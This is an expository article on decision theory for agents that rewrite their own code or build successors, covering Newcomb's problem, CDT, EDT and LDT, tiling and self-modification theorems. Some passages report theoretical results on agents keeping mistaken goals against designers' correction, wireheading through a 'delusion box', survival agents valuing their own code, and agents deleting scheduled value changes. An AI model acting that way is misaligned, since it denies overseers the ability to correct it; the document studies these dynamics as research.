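# Self-modification and successor agents in decision theory: which code should an agent choose to run?

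## What does it mean for an agent to choose its own code?

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, a firm, a computer program) ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. Most of the subject deals with choices among acts, such as whether to carry an umbrella or sell a share. A smaller literature deals with agents that can also choose among programs. Such an agent chooses code when it rewrites the program it runs or writes one for another machine that will act on its behalf.

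An agent's code can affect outcomes before it produces any act, because other people may read it, or guess what it will do, and respond. So even an agent that already picks the best available act on every occasion could gain by running code that picks in some other way. The main theories of rational choice differ on how much weight an agent should give to these responses.

### Code, policy and successor

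An agent's *code* is the text it runs. Its *policy* is the behavior that code produces, which Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, define as a function from all the agent's past actions and observations to its next action. Different codes can produce the same policy. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe two calculators of different design that both return 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Their circuits differ, but someone who only pressed the keys could not tell them apart.

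A *successor agent* is any agent that an earlier agent builds or turns itself into. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) models self-modification as a case of building. Its self-modifying AI is an agent whose decision system approves the construction of other agents, including ones very like itself. For the purpose of choosing code, this seems right. If an agent overwrites its program, the new program determines everything the machine does from then on, so the agent has to forecast that program's behaviour just as it would forecast the behaviour of a robot it had built. With self-modification, the new program runs on the old hardware and the old program stops. Those facts can change the payoffs, but the agent still has to choose one program from a list. The moment at which it chooses is the *rewriting time*.

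Textbook models mostly don't let an agent choose its own code. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, contrasts a man playing a video game with a robot in the real world. The man can treat himself as a single, unchanging thing outside the game. The robot is made of the same stuff as its surroundings, so it can alter its own parts, and it may run into a copy of itself. Everitt and colleagues add that treating an agent as separate from its environment is accurate for a chess program but not for a machine that must check, repair or upgrade itself.

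### Newcomb's problem and the exact copy

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor whose past forecasts were right 99% of the time has already made a forecast and left. She put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. (Dollars stand for utility here, so that a second million is worth as much as the first.)

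Philosophers remain divided over Newcomb's problem. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of 931 respondents favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one.

The other standard case is a Prisoner's Dilemma that an agent plays once against an exact copy of itself. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, set it up with two identical deterministic agents, each of which knows that the other is identical. They cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and the agent's own payoffs are these:

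| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 3 | 1 |

The agent scores one point more by defecting, whatever the copy does. But two identical deterministic programs in identical positions will make the same move, so the outcomes worth 3 and 0 cannot occur. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that this kind of dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the copy in the predictor's place.

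### Three theories, one formula each

According to every theory discussed here, an agent should maximise expected utility. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome *if* the agent performs the act. The theories differ in how they interpret this "if". We write *a* for an act, *o* for an outcome and U(*o*) for its utility.

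```
EDT:  choose the a that maximises  Σ P(o | a) · U(o)
CDT:  choose the a that maximises  Σ P(o | do(a)) · U(o)
LDT:  choose the a that maximises  Σ P(o | do(ALG = a)) · U(o)
```

In *evidential decision theory* (EDT), the "if" means ordinary conditional probability. The agent supposes it has learned that it does *a* and updates all its beliefs, including those about the past.

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) replaces conditioning with an intervention, written with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's do() operator. The operator sets one variable in a causal diagram, cuts the arrows leading into it, and recomputes everything downstream, leaving the rest unchanged. Everitt and colleagues show that the formulas for EDT and CDT differ only in how they weight facts hidden from the agent. Let *s* be such a fact, for example whether box B is full. Both theories calculate the probability of an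 outcome by summing over the possible values of *s*, but EDT weights each value by P(*s* | *a*) and CDT weights it by P(*s*).

*Logical decision theory* (LDT) is a family of theories in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision algorithm, here ALG, wherever anyone runs or predicts that algorithm. The formula above simplifies the one that Yudkowsky and Soares give for *functional decision theory* (FDT), their version of LDT. It applies Pearl's operator to a mathematical fact, what the algorithm returns. This requires a *logical counterfactual*, an account of what would be the case if a fixed algorithm returned something other than what it does return. Nobody has a fully satisfactory account.

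In Newcomb's problem, the EDT agent expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 from taking one box. From taking both, it expects a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, which comes to $11,000, so it takes one. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 for the EDT agent's first figure, but give $990,000 for the same calculation for FDT.) The CDT agent assigns a fixed probability *p* to the box already being full. One box is then worth $1,000,000*p* and both are worth $1,000,000*p* + $1,000, so it takes both whatever the value of *p*. Since a good predictor will have predicted this, the CDT agent usually gets only $1,000. The LDT agent calculates the same two values as the EDT agent, because changing its algorithm's output also changes the prediction, and it takes one box.

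The copy case has the same result. If *p* is the probability that the copy cooperates, a CDT agent values cooperation at 2*p* and defection at 2*p* + 1, so it defects. EDT and LDT agents compare 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, so they cooperate.

EDT and LDT are different theories, and they disagree in a case described by Everitt and colleagues. A parasite makes its hosts ill and also makes them fond of cats. Someone hands the agent a kitten, which it would enjoy petting. Hosts pet kittens more often, so petting is evidence of having the parasite, and the EDT agent refrains. This is a poor reason to refrain, because refraining doesn't cure the illness. The CDT agent pets the kitten. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an older case with the same structure, about smoking, in which the FDT agent makes the same choice as the CDT agent because the illness is only correlated with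 the choice and doesn't run or model the agent's algorithm.

### From acts to codes

To turn these into theories of which program to write, put a program *p* where the act stood:

```
EDT:  choose the p that maximises  Σ P(o | my code is p) · U(o)
CDT:  choose the p that maximises  Σ P(o | do(my code is p)) · U(o)
LDT:  choose the p that maximises  Σ P(o | do(ALG = p)) · U(o)
```

The EDT agent conditions on the fact that it runs *p*. The CDT agent imagines intervening to install *p*, while holding fixed everything that the installation does not cause. In the LDT line, ALG is still the algorithm that chooses at rewriting time, but its output is now the text of a program. The agent supposes that ALG outputs this text wherever anyone runs or predicts ALG.

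If the predictor in Newcomb's problem reads the agent's new code before filling the boxes, all three formulas include the million dollars in the value of a one-boxing program. If the predictor instead relies on a copy of the old code made before the agent changed it, the CDT formula no longer does. The successor a CDT agent would build, called Son-of-CDT, therefore depends on when the agent builds it.

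Choosing among programs still requires LDT to use logical counterfactuals, such as "what if this program returned something else?" This is so even though "what if I ran a different program?" seems a more ordinary question. Yudkowsky and Soares reach this conclusion by considering a variant of FDT in which the agent goes through a list of decision functions, works out how well it would do with each, and imitates the best. The predictor is modelling the function that searches the list. For the forecast to match the act, the agent must therefore imagine that everyone who predicts the searching function predicts as though it behaved like the function being evaluated, which is again a logical counterfactual.

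EDT has a different problem, because a conditional probability is undefined when the condition has probability zero. An EDT agent that is certain it will not write *p* therefore cannot evaluate *p*. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem for acts by requiring the agent's model to give every act positive probability. An EDT agent choosing among programs would likewise need to give positive probability to writing each one.

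The same paper also considers a halfway step that replaces single acts with whole policies. This makes no difference for CDT, because intervening on the agent's entire future policy yields the same belief about the next observation as intervening on the next act. It does make a difference for EDT, as a variant of the parasite case shows. Suppose a doctor can test for the parasite and remove it, for a fee, before any kitten appears. An agent that conditions only on its next act pays for the visit. An agent that conditions on its whole policy notes that it would leave a kitten alone if it met one and takes this as a sign of good health. It therefore keeps the money, although it has inferred its health only from its own plans and has learned nothing about its body.

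The causal result does not show that policies and acts are interchangeable for CDT in general. In that model, the agent intervenes on its future acts one by one, and a future act causes nothing earlier than itself. Code stored in memory can affect events before any of those acts take place, because someone can read it first.

### The choice as a program

The barest version of the problem dispenses with conditioning and intervention altogether. Write the world as a function, Env, that accepts a policy and returns a utility, and pick the policy that maximises Env(policy). For the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, this takes a few lines:

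```python
PAYOFF = {("C", "C"): 2, ("C", "D"): 0,
          ("D", "C"): 3, ("D", "D"): 1}

def env(policy):
    own_move = policy()
    copy_move = policy()     # the copy runs the same policy
    return PAYOFF[own_move, copy_move]

def cooperate(): return "C"
def defect(): return "D"

best = max([cooperate, defect], key=env)
```

Here `env(cooperate)` returns 2 and `env(defect)` returns 1, so `best` is `cooperate`. The function links the agent to its copy by calling `policy` twice, so it needs no special operator. Newcomb's problem looks almost the same, with the first call as the prediction and the second as the choice. If the predictor is perfect, the policy of taking one box gets $1,000,000 and the policy of taking both gets $1,000.

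The listing states the goal clearly, but it assumes a lot. The line that computes `best` runs outside `env`, just as the man playing the video game is outside the game. A robot would have to run this search inside the world, where a predictor could model the search too. Defenders of CDT will also object that the listing never lets the agent depart from its policy at the moment of action. The argument between CDT and LDT is largely about whether that is a fault.

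Another, simpler limitation is that the function calls the policy and uses only its answer, so the result does not depend on the policy's code or how long that code took to run.

### Three ways a program affects the world

A program affects the world most obviously through the acts it produces. These effects depend only on the program's policy, so if two programs always issue the same commands, their acts have the same effects, even if their code differs.

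An agent's code also affects the world through the predictions that others make from it. These predictions need not be perfect to matter. By the EDT and LDT calculations, taking one box in Newcomb's problem beats taking two once the prediction is more than 50.05% likely to be right, whichever way the agent chooses. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, cooperating is better once the other player matches the agent's move more than 75% of the time. At the 90% that Soares and Fallenstein use as an example, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2. Everitt and colleagues give the examples of employers judging whether an applicant is trustworthy and parents guessing what a child intends, and they note that a predictor may have access to an AI's source code. Most such predictors care only about what the agent will do, so two programs with the same policy again do equally well, unless a predictor responds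 to the wording of the code itself.

Finally, running a program takes time, memory and energy. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) proposes a measure of intelligence for agents whose environment does their computing, can modify them, and limits their time and memory. Under such limits, codes with the same policy can differ in value. Suppose two programs both take one box, but one is a single line of code and the other works out the answer from scratch, using $50 of electricity. The predictor treats them alike, but the first is worth $990,000 and the second $989,950. Standard models tend to leave out this difference. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that may overheat when some of its actions take more computation than others. They doubt that CDT can account for the heat if its causal diagram shows the action as a single node and omits the transistors that compute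 it.

### Agents that approve of their own kind

An agent that has a way of rating programs can use it to rate programs of its own kind. The agent is *reflectively consistent* if it would approve a successor of its own kind, and *reflectively stable* if it would approve only successors of its own kind.

The stock example is a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a fixed target and does nothing if no plan does. The essay *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes one that values each paperclip equally and has a target of 9, so it accepts a 90% chance of ten paperclips. Suppose this agent considers two successors. It expects one, another satisficer, to make 9.5 paperclips, and the other, a maximiser that makes as many as it can, to make nine million. Both meet the target, so it may approve either. It is therefore reflectively consistent but not reflectively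 stable, as Yudkowsky concludes about satisficers generally in *Reflective stability*. The essay's title implies more, that the satisficer *wants* to become a maximiser. This doesn't follow from the definition alone, because a satisficer is indifferent among plans that meet its target. It would require a further assumption, such as that building a maximiser is the easiest or surest way to reach the target.

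An agent is stable with respect to particular traits, and a stable trait need not be a good one. Yudkowsky's example is a utility function that counts only paperclips. An agent with that utility function will try to build only other paperclip maximisers. CDT, by contrast, fails even the test of consistency when a CDT agent foresees certain interactions with predictors or copies of itself.

More recent work often uses a third term. A property *tiles* if agents that have it are not motivated to remove it from their successors. An agent that is indifferent between keeping and dropping the property meets this condition, but not the condition for stability. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) looks for conditions under which properties tile. Earlier work concentrated on agents that must prove that their actions meet some standard, and it ran into serious obstacles from Löb's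 theorem, a result in logic. The paper instead studies agents that maximise expected utility, and sketches basic tiling results for several versions of *updateless decision theory*, a member of the LDT family that rates actions or whole policies by the agent's prior beliefs, without updating them on observations.

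## When is an agent's own code not the best code to run?

An agent that already runs the best program for its situation has nothing to gain from rewriting itself. Researchers have proved versions of this seemingly obvious claim, and the proofs are useful mainly because they identify the assumptions required. Where one of those assumptions fails, some other program may do better.

### An agent with no reason to change

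*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) presents a result of this kind that Hibbard first published in 2012. At each step, his agent uses its history *h*, the record of its past acts and observations, to choose both an act and the program that will make the next step's choice. The agent keeps its code by choosing its current program again.

Hibbard values a program π as follows:

```
v(π, h)  = u(h) + γ · v(π', ha')       where π(h) = (a', π')
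v(π, ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) · v(π, hao)     summed over observations o
```

Here u(*h*) is the utility of the history so far, γ is a discount factor that makes later utility count for less, and ρ is the agent's probability for each observation *o*. In the first line, π performs the act *a'* and the program π' runs next, so the value of π is the current utility plus the discounted value of what π' achieves. The second line averages over what the agent might observe next. The optimal agent, π\*, picks the act and next program with the highest value after every history.

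Hibbard's Proposition 8.1 is that π\* never switches to a different program. He assumes that the environment can access the agent only through its actions and observations, that the agent has enough computing power to solve the equations, and that it switches programs only for a strict gain.

Suppose that after some history π\* hands over to another program, π', while performing the act *a'*. Since the agent changes only for a strict gain, this pair must be worth more than every pair in which π\* keeps itself, including the one with the same act *a'*. Those two pairs differ only in which program chooses next, so there must be some observation after which π' is worth more than π\*. Both have collected the same utility by then, so π' can be worth more only if it chooses a better pair from there on. But π\* chooses the best pair after every history, so no program can choose a better one, and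 the supposition is false.

Without the rule about strict gains, the agent could swap its code for any equally good code. Orseau and Ring's *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011) presents an earlier model in which an agent can rewrite its program but not the hardware that executes it. That model does not specify how the agent chooses among equally good programs. Hibbard adopts the stricter rule of the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the new version is worth more. Hibbard argues that nobody would go to the effort of a rewrite for no improvement.

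Hibbard concludes that the agent will not change its utility function or its discount factor. But if the agent looks ahead to see whether a different prediction model ρ would serve it better, it has to make that forecast with its current ρ. It can find out which model is more accurate only by comparing the models with what has happened. Hibbard therefore makes the improvement of ρ part of the agent's design rather than leaving it to the agent's choice.

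### Three ways of valuing the future

Hibbard's agent sensibly judges the future by its current utility function and foresees that a new program will behave differently from the old one. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines what happens to agents that fail to do one or both.

Each act in their model also has two parts. One is an ordinary act in the world, such as a chess move, and the other selects the agent's next policy or next utility function. The agent has to select a policy by name, and there are too many policies for each to have a name. Computer programs are the natural names, so in effect the agent picks code, which an interpreter turns into a policy. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification here. A policy already covers what to do after every possible history, so a program that revises its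 estimates as it gains experience is still following one policy.

Everitt and colleagues then define three agents, which differ in how they value an act. In simplified notation, with *h'* for the history after the act and its result:

```
hedonistic:  E[ u_next(h') + γ · V(current policy, h') ]
ignorant:    E[ u_now(h')  + γ · V(current policy, h') ]
realistic:   E[ u_now(h')  + γ · V(next policy, h')    ]
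```

The hedonistic agent evaluates each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant agent uses its current utility function but assumes its current policy will keep choosing its actions, even if it modifies itself. The realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it recognizes that the policy it installs will make the later choices.

Their running example is a general-purpose agent that plays chess by sending text commands. The agent discovers that the interface also accepts a command that replaces its utility function with one that returns 1 in every situation. To put numbers on this, suppose that two games remain, that a win is worth 1 and anything else 0, and that the agent wins 60% of the games it tries to win. It will play the first game properly in any case, and it can send the command during that game. With the new utility function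 it would have no reason to prefer one move to another, so suppose that it would play the second game at random and win 10% of the time. Ignoring the discount, the three agents value their options like this:

| | Keep the chess goal | Switch to "return 1" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hedonistic** | 1.2 | 2.0 | Switches |
| **Ignorant** | 1.2 | 1.2 | Could do either |
| **Realistic** | 1.2 | 0.7 | Keeps the goal |

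Only the realistic agent correctly estimates its expected number of wins after the switch, 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. The hedonistic agent gives itself the maximum score for both games, and the ignorant agent expects its old policy to play the second game.

Everitt and colleagues prove a general theorem for each type. A hedonistic agent can do no better than to install the constant utility function and keep it. An ignorant agent is indifferent among all self-modifications, so it may wreck itself by accident. Theorem 16 covers realistic agents. If such an agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic formula, then at every later time, whatever the agent has observed, the action it chooses has the same value under its *original* utility function as the action its original policy would have chosen.

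The proof is by induction on time steps. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor that would act suboptimally after some observation. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so handing over to this successor is worth strictly less than handing over to the original policy. An optimal agent won't choose it, so the next policy also acts optimally, and the same argument applies to every later policy.

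Unlike Hibbard's proposition, the result of Everitt and colleagues needs no rule about ties, and it covers every optimal policy, whereas Hibbard shows only that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent's modifications do no harm, which is weaker than their summary that such an agent "will not self-modify". The agent may still swap its program for another that acts equally well, or for one that would act badly only in situations it will never reach. They also assume that the agent knows which of its acts modify it, and they concede that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since the formula defines value as expected performance.

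Keeping the same utility function also has drawbacks. An agent with a mistaken utility function will keep the mistake and resist designers who try to correct it. An agent can also tamper with the evidence that reaches it without changing its code. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this with a "delusion box", which lets an agent set its own observations. They argue that an agent built to maximise a reward signal will use the box once it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − *r*) to the box's existence, where *r* is the average reward it expects without the box. If *r* is 0.5, that threshold is two thirds. Theorem 16 does not rule this out, because the agent's utility function, which counts reward, never changes.

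### Three conditions

Hibbard's proposition and Theorem 16 differ in their details, but an argument that an agent should keep its own code needs something like these conditions:

- Payoffs depend only on the agent's policy.
- The agent's later selves judge by the same utilities, beliefs and counterfactuals as the self that could do the rewriting.
- The agent's current policy is already the best one by that standard.

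When payoffs depend only on policy, programs with the same policy earn the same payoff, so an agent that already has the best policy can't gain by running other code. The agent must also agree with its later selves, because it relies on them to carry out the policy. If any of these conditions fails, it is easy to find a case in which another program is better.

An agent's current policy may not be the best by its own judgment. For example, an agent might choose between two levers, estimating that the left one pays $10 and the right one $5. Its programmers have made it explore by pulling the apparently worse lever one time in ten, in case its estimates are wrong. It therefore expects an average of $9.50 a pull, but would expect $10 from a successor that always pulls the left lever. Everitt and colleagues warn that realistic agents may for this reason turn themselves into agents that never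 explore. The change is an improvement by the agent's present estimates, but it removes the means of discovering that those estimates are bad. An agent with bugs or errors in its reasoning could also gain from a rewrite, though its mistakes may make it hard to tell which rewrites are improvements.

An agent may also have reason to rewrite its code if its utilities are going to change. Suppose a robot cares only about paperclips today but is programmed to care only about staples from tomorrow, when it will have enough wire to make 100 of either. By today's utilities, leaving the code alone is worth nothing, because tomorrow's robot will make staples, while deleting the scheduled change is worth 100 paperclips. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about agents that learn their values. If learning works by replacing one utility function with another, a realistic agent will want to turn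 itself into one that has stopped learning.

This trouble depends on how the engineers write the goal. Hibbard discusses Daniel Dewey's proposal for an agent that has a pool of possible utility functions and gives each a probability that depends on its history. Hibbard points out that the probability-weighted average of these functions is a single utility function that never changes. By Hibbard's own proposition, an agent that maximises this average has no reason to stop learning. The robot's engineers could likewise give it one fixed goal from the start, to make paperclips today and staples tomorrow. The robot would then make staples tomorrow without changing its code.

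A change in beliefs can have the same effect as a change in utilities. Imagine an agent that has watched a coin for months and concluded that it lands heads 90% of the time. Tonight a maintenance reset will erase the agent's records and restore its factory belief that the coin lands tails 90% of the time. Tomorrow the agent will win $10 if it calls the coin correctly. By its present beliefs, the program it will have after the reset, which will call tails, is worth $1, and a program that simply calls heads is worth $9. The agent has a reason to rewrite itself because it expects to choose worse after the reset. Ordinary learning does not give it this kind of reason, because it expects more evidence to improve its choices.

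An agent's earlier and later selves can also share utilities and beliefs but disagree about what *would* happen if they acted differently. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a CDT agent is in this position when its counterfactuals change over time.

### Fair and unfair problems

Code can affect payoffs in several ways, and only some of them violate the condition that payoffs depend only on policy.

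Suppose a city charges delivery robots $100 for walking east. A robot that never walks east pays nothing, whatever its program. One that needs to go east will take a detour if the detour costs less than $100. The charge gives a robot with the best policy no reason to rewrite itself, because that policy already accounts for the charge.

Now suppose the city instead charges $100 to every robot whose program is in C++, wherever it walks. Such a robot can avoid the charge only by translating its program into another language before the inspectors arrive. If the translation costs $30, the robot saves $70, although the new program will send it down the same streets.

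A decision problem is *fair* if its payoff depends on the agent's policy and not on the code that produces it. The charge for walking east is fair, but the charge for C++ is not. Yudkowsky used a distinction like this in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), and he and Soares rely on it in *Functional Decision Theory*. "Fair" is a technical term here and has no bearing on whether a charge is justified.

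An agent's policy includes what it would do in situations that never arise. A problem can therefore be fair even if someone reads the agent's code, as long as the reader responds only to what the code would do. By this definition Newcomb's problem is fair when the predictor is perfect, since any two programs that would take one box get the same $1,000,000. (Whether the problem is fair in the ordinary sense of the word is a matter of dispute between defenders and critics of CDT.)

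Hibbard's assumption is more demanding than fairness. He requires that the environment have access to the agent only through its acts and observations, which rules out a predictor who reads the agent's code. Everitt and colleagues also rule out such a predictor. They assume that what the agent observes cannot depend on its self-modifications, which they call reasonable if the agent's internals have "some integrity". When a predictor reads the new program before filling the boxes, the contents of box B do depend on the modification. So the theorems don't apply to Newcomb's problem, and their conclusion fails there even though the problem is fair. An agent that would take both boxes once the predictor has left does not have the best available policy, and it can gain $999,000 by installing a one-boxing program before the predictor reads its code.

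In Orseau and Ring's 2011 model, the environment could read the agent's program, and in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* it can also write to it. Ring and Orseau describe a "survival agent" that gets utility 1 at every step at which its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. This agent judges its own code to be the best code to run because its utility depends only on keeping that code. An environment can train it to avoid an act by deleting its program for one step whenever it performs that act. Once the agent believes the deletion is probable enough, it never performs the act again, and so never finds out whether the danger has passed.

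Their reward-maximising agent comes to behave like the survival agent. With a delusion box, it can give itself the maximum reward at every step for as long as its program is running. In a simplified case where the only other program it could become is a simpleton that earns nothing, its best course is identical to the survival agent's. The agent therefore has a strong reason to keep its own code, but that reason comes from the payoffs of one odd situation and is little evidence of whether the code is good at anything else.

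### A punisher for every program

One might still hope for a program so good that no agent running it would ever have reason to change. A simple argument shows that there isn't one. Let P be any program that reads a description of its environment and then goes left or right, always giving the same answer to the same description. Here are two environments made to defeat it:

```python
def punish_code(agent_code, act):
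    return 0 if agent_code == P_CODE else 1

def punish_act(act):
    return 0 if act == P(punish_act) else 1
```

The first function compares the agent's code with the text of P and returns 0 if they match and 1 otherwise, even if the code is a copy of P with one comment added. It works like the charge for C++, but penalizes a single program instead of a language. Someone could write such a function for any program, so every program gets 0 in some environment. An agent that knew it was about to enter that environment would do better to run a different program.

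This problem is unfair, but the second function, `punish_act`, defines a fair one. It computes what P would do when given the description of `punish_act`, and gives 1 for doing the opposite. If P would go left, `punish_act` gives 1 to any program that goes right, whatever its reason, which is why the problem is fair. P still gets 0, while a program that always goes right gets 1. Further analysis of the description can't help P, because `punish_act` rewards the opposite of whatever P chooses.

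This is a *diagonal* argument, related to the one Alan Turing used to show that no program can decide for every program whether it will halt. It means that every such program fails the third condition, that the agent's current policy is already the best, in at least one fair problem.

An agent's own code is not the best code to run when it is deterministic and a program that chooses at random would do better. Hibbard illustrates this with matching pennies, in which two players each place a coin heads up or tails up, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they don't. An opponent who can predict a deterministic player beats it every time, but a player who chooses at random with equal odds wins half the games on average against anybody. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) shows the same advantage in environments that can alter an agent's memory. Hibbard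 reports that Orseau and Ring constructed one in which every deterministic reward-maximising agent gets nothing, while an agent that picks at random among *n* acts gets 1/*n* on average. They also show that only truly random behaviour is optimal in some environments.

Choosing at random does not protect an agent from `punish_code`, which penalizes it for its source code regardless of what it does. An agent should therefore weigh environments by how likely it is to meet them, rather than look for code that is best in all of them. Suppose a C++ robot puts a 1% chance on meeting an inspector who charges $100. Its expected loss is $1, so a $30 translation would waste money. The mere possibility of a punisher deserves even less weight, because someone could instead have built a punisher for any program the agent might switch to.

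### When the computing itself matters

Most of the results so far ignore the computing resources needed to run a program. Hibbard assumes the agent has adequate resources. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, the agent and the environment take turns, and the agent can take any amount of time to think before it acts.

The code an agent runs can affect its results in ways that its policy doesn't capture, as in Soares and Fallenstein's example of an overheating machine. Suppose the machine earns $100 for opening the correct one of two valves, which is the left one. Its program works out the answer from scratch, which takes so much computation that there is a 30% chance the processor overheats and shuts down with both valves closed. A one-line program that opens the left valve runs cool and always succeeds. The two programs have the same policy, but the first has an expected value of $70 and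 the second $100.

The machine can benefit from this only if it finds the one-line program ahead of time. It can do the calculation the night before, when the room is cold, then store the answer and earn the full $100. If it waits until it has to open a valve, searching for cooler code may heat the processor as much as the original calculation would have.

Everitt and colleagues recognise that some self-modifications are worth making because they save computing time and leave behaviour much the same. They give this as a reason not to penalise self-modification in the utility function. In their model, though, a faster program with the same behaviour has the same value as the slower one, so the agent may speed itself up but has no reason to.

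Computing power also matters when agents try to predict one another, and in matching pennies it helps to have more. Hibbard ran experiments in which two players used lookup tables to learn each other's habits. A player's table grew when the player won and shrank when the player lost. Over a wide range of settings, one player eventually took all the table space and the other never recovered. Making the players choose at random more often kept the contest stable.

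In other games the better predictor earns less. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, due to Vladimir Slepnev, in which a human and an artificial agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The agent runs updateless decision theory and can simulate the human perfectly. The human can't simulate the agent, but has heard that it is an excellent predictor. So the human writes 9, trusting the agent to foresee this. The agent does, and writes 1, because any higher number would leave it with nothing.

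The agent would do better with a cruder program that always writes 5, provided that the human knows about the change. The human will then write 5 too, and the agent will get $5 instead of $1. But if the agent rewrites itself in secret, the human still writes 9, the total is 14, and neither gets anything. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm an agent. One can reply that this is just what happens when agents respond to each other, and that a driver who can't see the other car has the same kind of advantage in a game of chicken. That may well be right about the game, but the agent still has a reason to replace its code.

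Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem, now known as *Agent Simulates Predictor*, that raises the same difficulty. The predictor has less computing power than the agent, so she can't simulate it in detail and relies on a general understanding of how it makes decisions. The agent, which again runs updateless decision theory, can simulate her completely, so it works out whether box B is full before it chooses. It then treats the contents as settled, and whether the box is full or empty, it gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. The predictor understands such agents well enough to foresee this, so she leaves box B empty and the agent gets $1,000. A simpler agent that was plainly going to take one box would have got $1,000,000.

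*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* works through two formal versions of the problem to find out when the extra power does harm. The agent and the predictor both reason by searching for proofs. One uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers, and can search without limit. The other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, but can search only proofs up to a certain length. ZFC is strong enough to prove that whatever Peano arithmetic proves about whole numbers is true. So one side has more computing power and the other has stronger axioms.

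The agent follows the same procedure in both versions. It looks for a proof that one of its acts would yield $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and performs the first act for which it finds such a proof. If it finds none, it takes both boxes. The predictor tries to prove what the agent will do, and fills box B only if she proves that it will take one box.

The agent does well in the version where it has the stronger axioms and the predictor has the unlimited search. The agent can give a short proof that it will take one box if and only if the predictor can prove that it will. From this it deduces that taking one box yields $1,000,000. If ZFC is consistent, the agent will find no proof that either act yields $1,001,000. So it takes one box, which the predictor has filled because it can follow the agent's whole calculation.

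The other version swaps their abilities. The agent has the unlimited search and can follow the predictor's calculation to the end. If the predictor fills box B, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and takes both. If she leaves it empty, the agent proves that taking both yields $1,000, finds no proof of anything better, and takes both. The predictor has a short proof that the agent will take both boxes either way, so she leaves box B empty.

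In this losing version, the agent's axioms are too weak to show that the predictor's axioms are consistent. A commenter on the essay observes that taking both boxes might therefore be the right choice, since the agent has no reason to trust the predictor's proofs. The commenter still worries that the agent proves that taking one box would yield nothing, and never proves that it would yield the million. This suggests that the agent loses partly because of how it reasons about acts it won't perform, and not just because of how much computing power it has.

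Whatever the diagnosis, an agent that can choose its code before the prediction can easily fix the problem by replacing its elaborate program with a single line that takes one box. A weak predictor can tell what such simple code will do, so the agent earns $999,000 more with it.

It is less clear whether Agent Simulates Predictor is a fair problem. Suppose two programs both take one box, but one does so in a single line of code and the other after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow. She fills box B for the first and may leave it empty for the second. The same policy can then get different payoffs, so the problem is unfair by the strict definition. But if the agent and predictor meet many times, and the predictor learns from earlier meetings, she will eventually predict a consistent one-boxer correctly, however complicated its program. In the long run, only the agent's policy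 matters. An agent that can keep taking one box, even when it has already worked out that the box is full, can then collect the million repeatedly without changing its code.

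## What would a causal decision theorist turn itself into?

If a predictor is going to read its program, a CDT agent can recognize that a one-boxing program would earn more. It may therefore replace itself with a program that no longer follows CDT. But the agent has reason to do this only for predictions that the replacement can still influence, so its successor will one-box on those predictions and two-box on the rest.

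### Newcomb's problem with a rewrite

Suppose the agent chooses its new code at 7:00 and faces the two boxes at 8:00. The predictor reads the agent's code once, and her forecast is right with probability *q* whichever way the agent chooses. She may read the code at 7:01 or at 6:59, and the causal diagrams for the two cases differ:

```
Read at 7:01
  rewrite (7:00) --> reading --> box B ----------> payoff
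  rewrite (7:00) --> choice (8:00) --------------> payoff

Read at 6:59
  old code --> reading --> box B ----------------> payoff
  old code --> rewrite (7:00) --> choice (8:00) -> payoff
```

A CDT agent evaluates a program by intervening on the rewrite. If the predictor reads at 7:01, box B lies downstream of the rewrite. If she reads at 6:59 it doesn't, so the agent gives the box some fixed probability *p* of being full. The two programs are then worth:

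| Program installed at 7:00 | Read at 7:01 | Read at 6:59 |
|---|---|---|
| **One-boxer** | $1,000,000*q* | $1,000,000*p* |
| **Two-boxer** | $1,000,000(1 − *q*) + $1,000 | $1,000,000*p* + $1,000 |

In the 7:01 column, the one-boxer is worth more when *q* exceeds 0.5005 (2,000,000*q* > 1,001,000). At 99% accuracy, it is worth $979,000 more. In the 6:59 column, the two-boxer is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is. A CDT agent already takes both boxes, so in that case it can leave its code alone.

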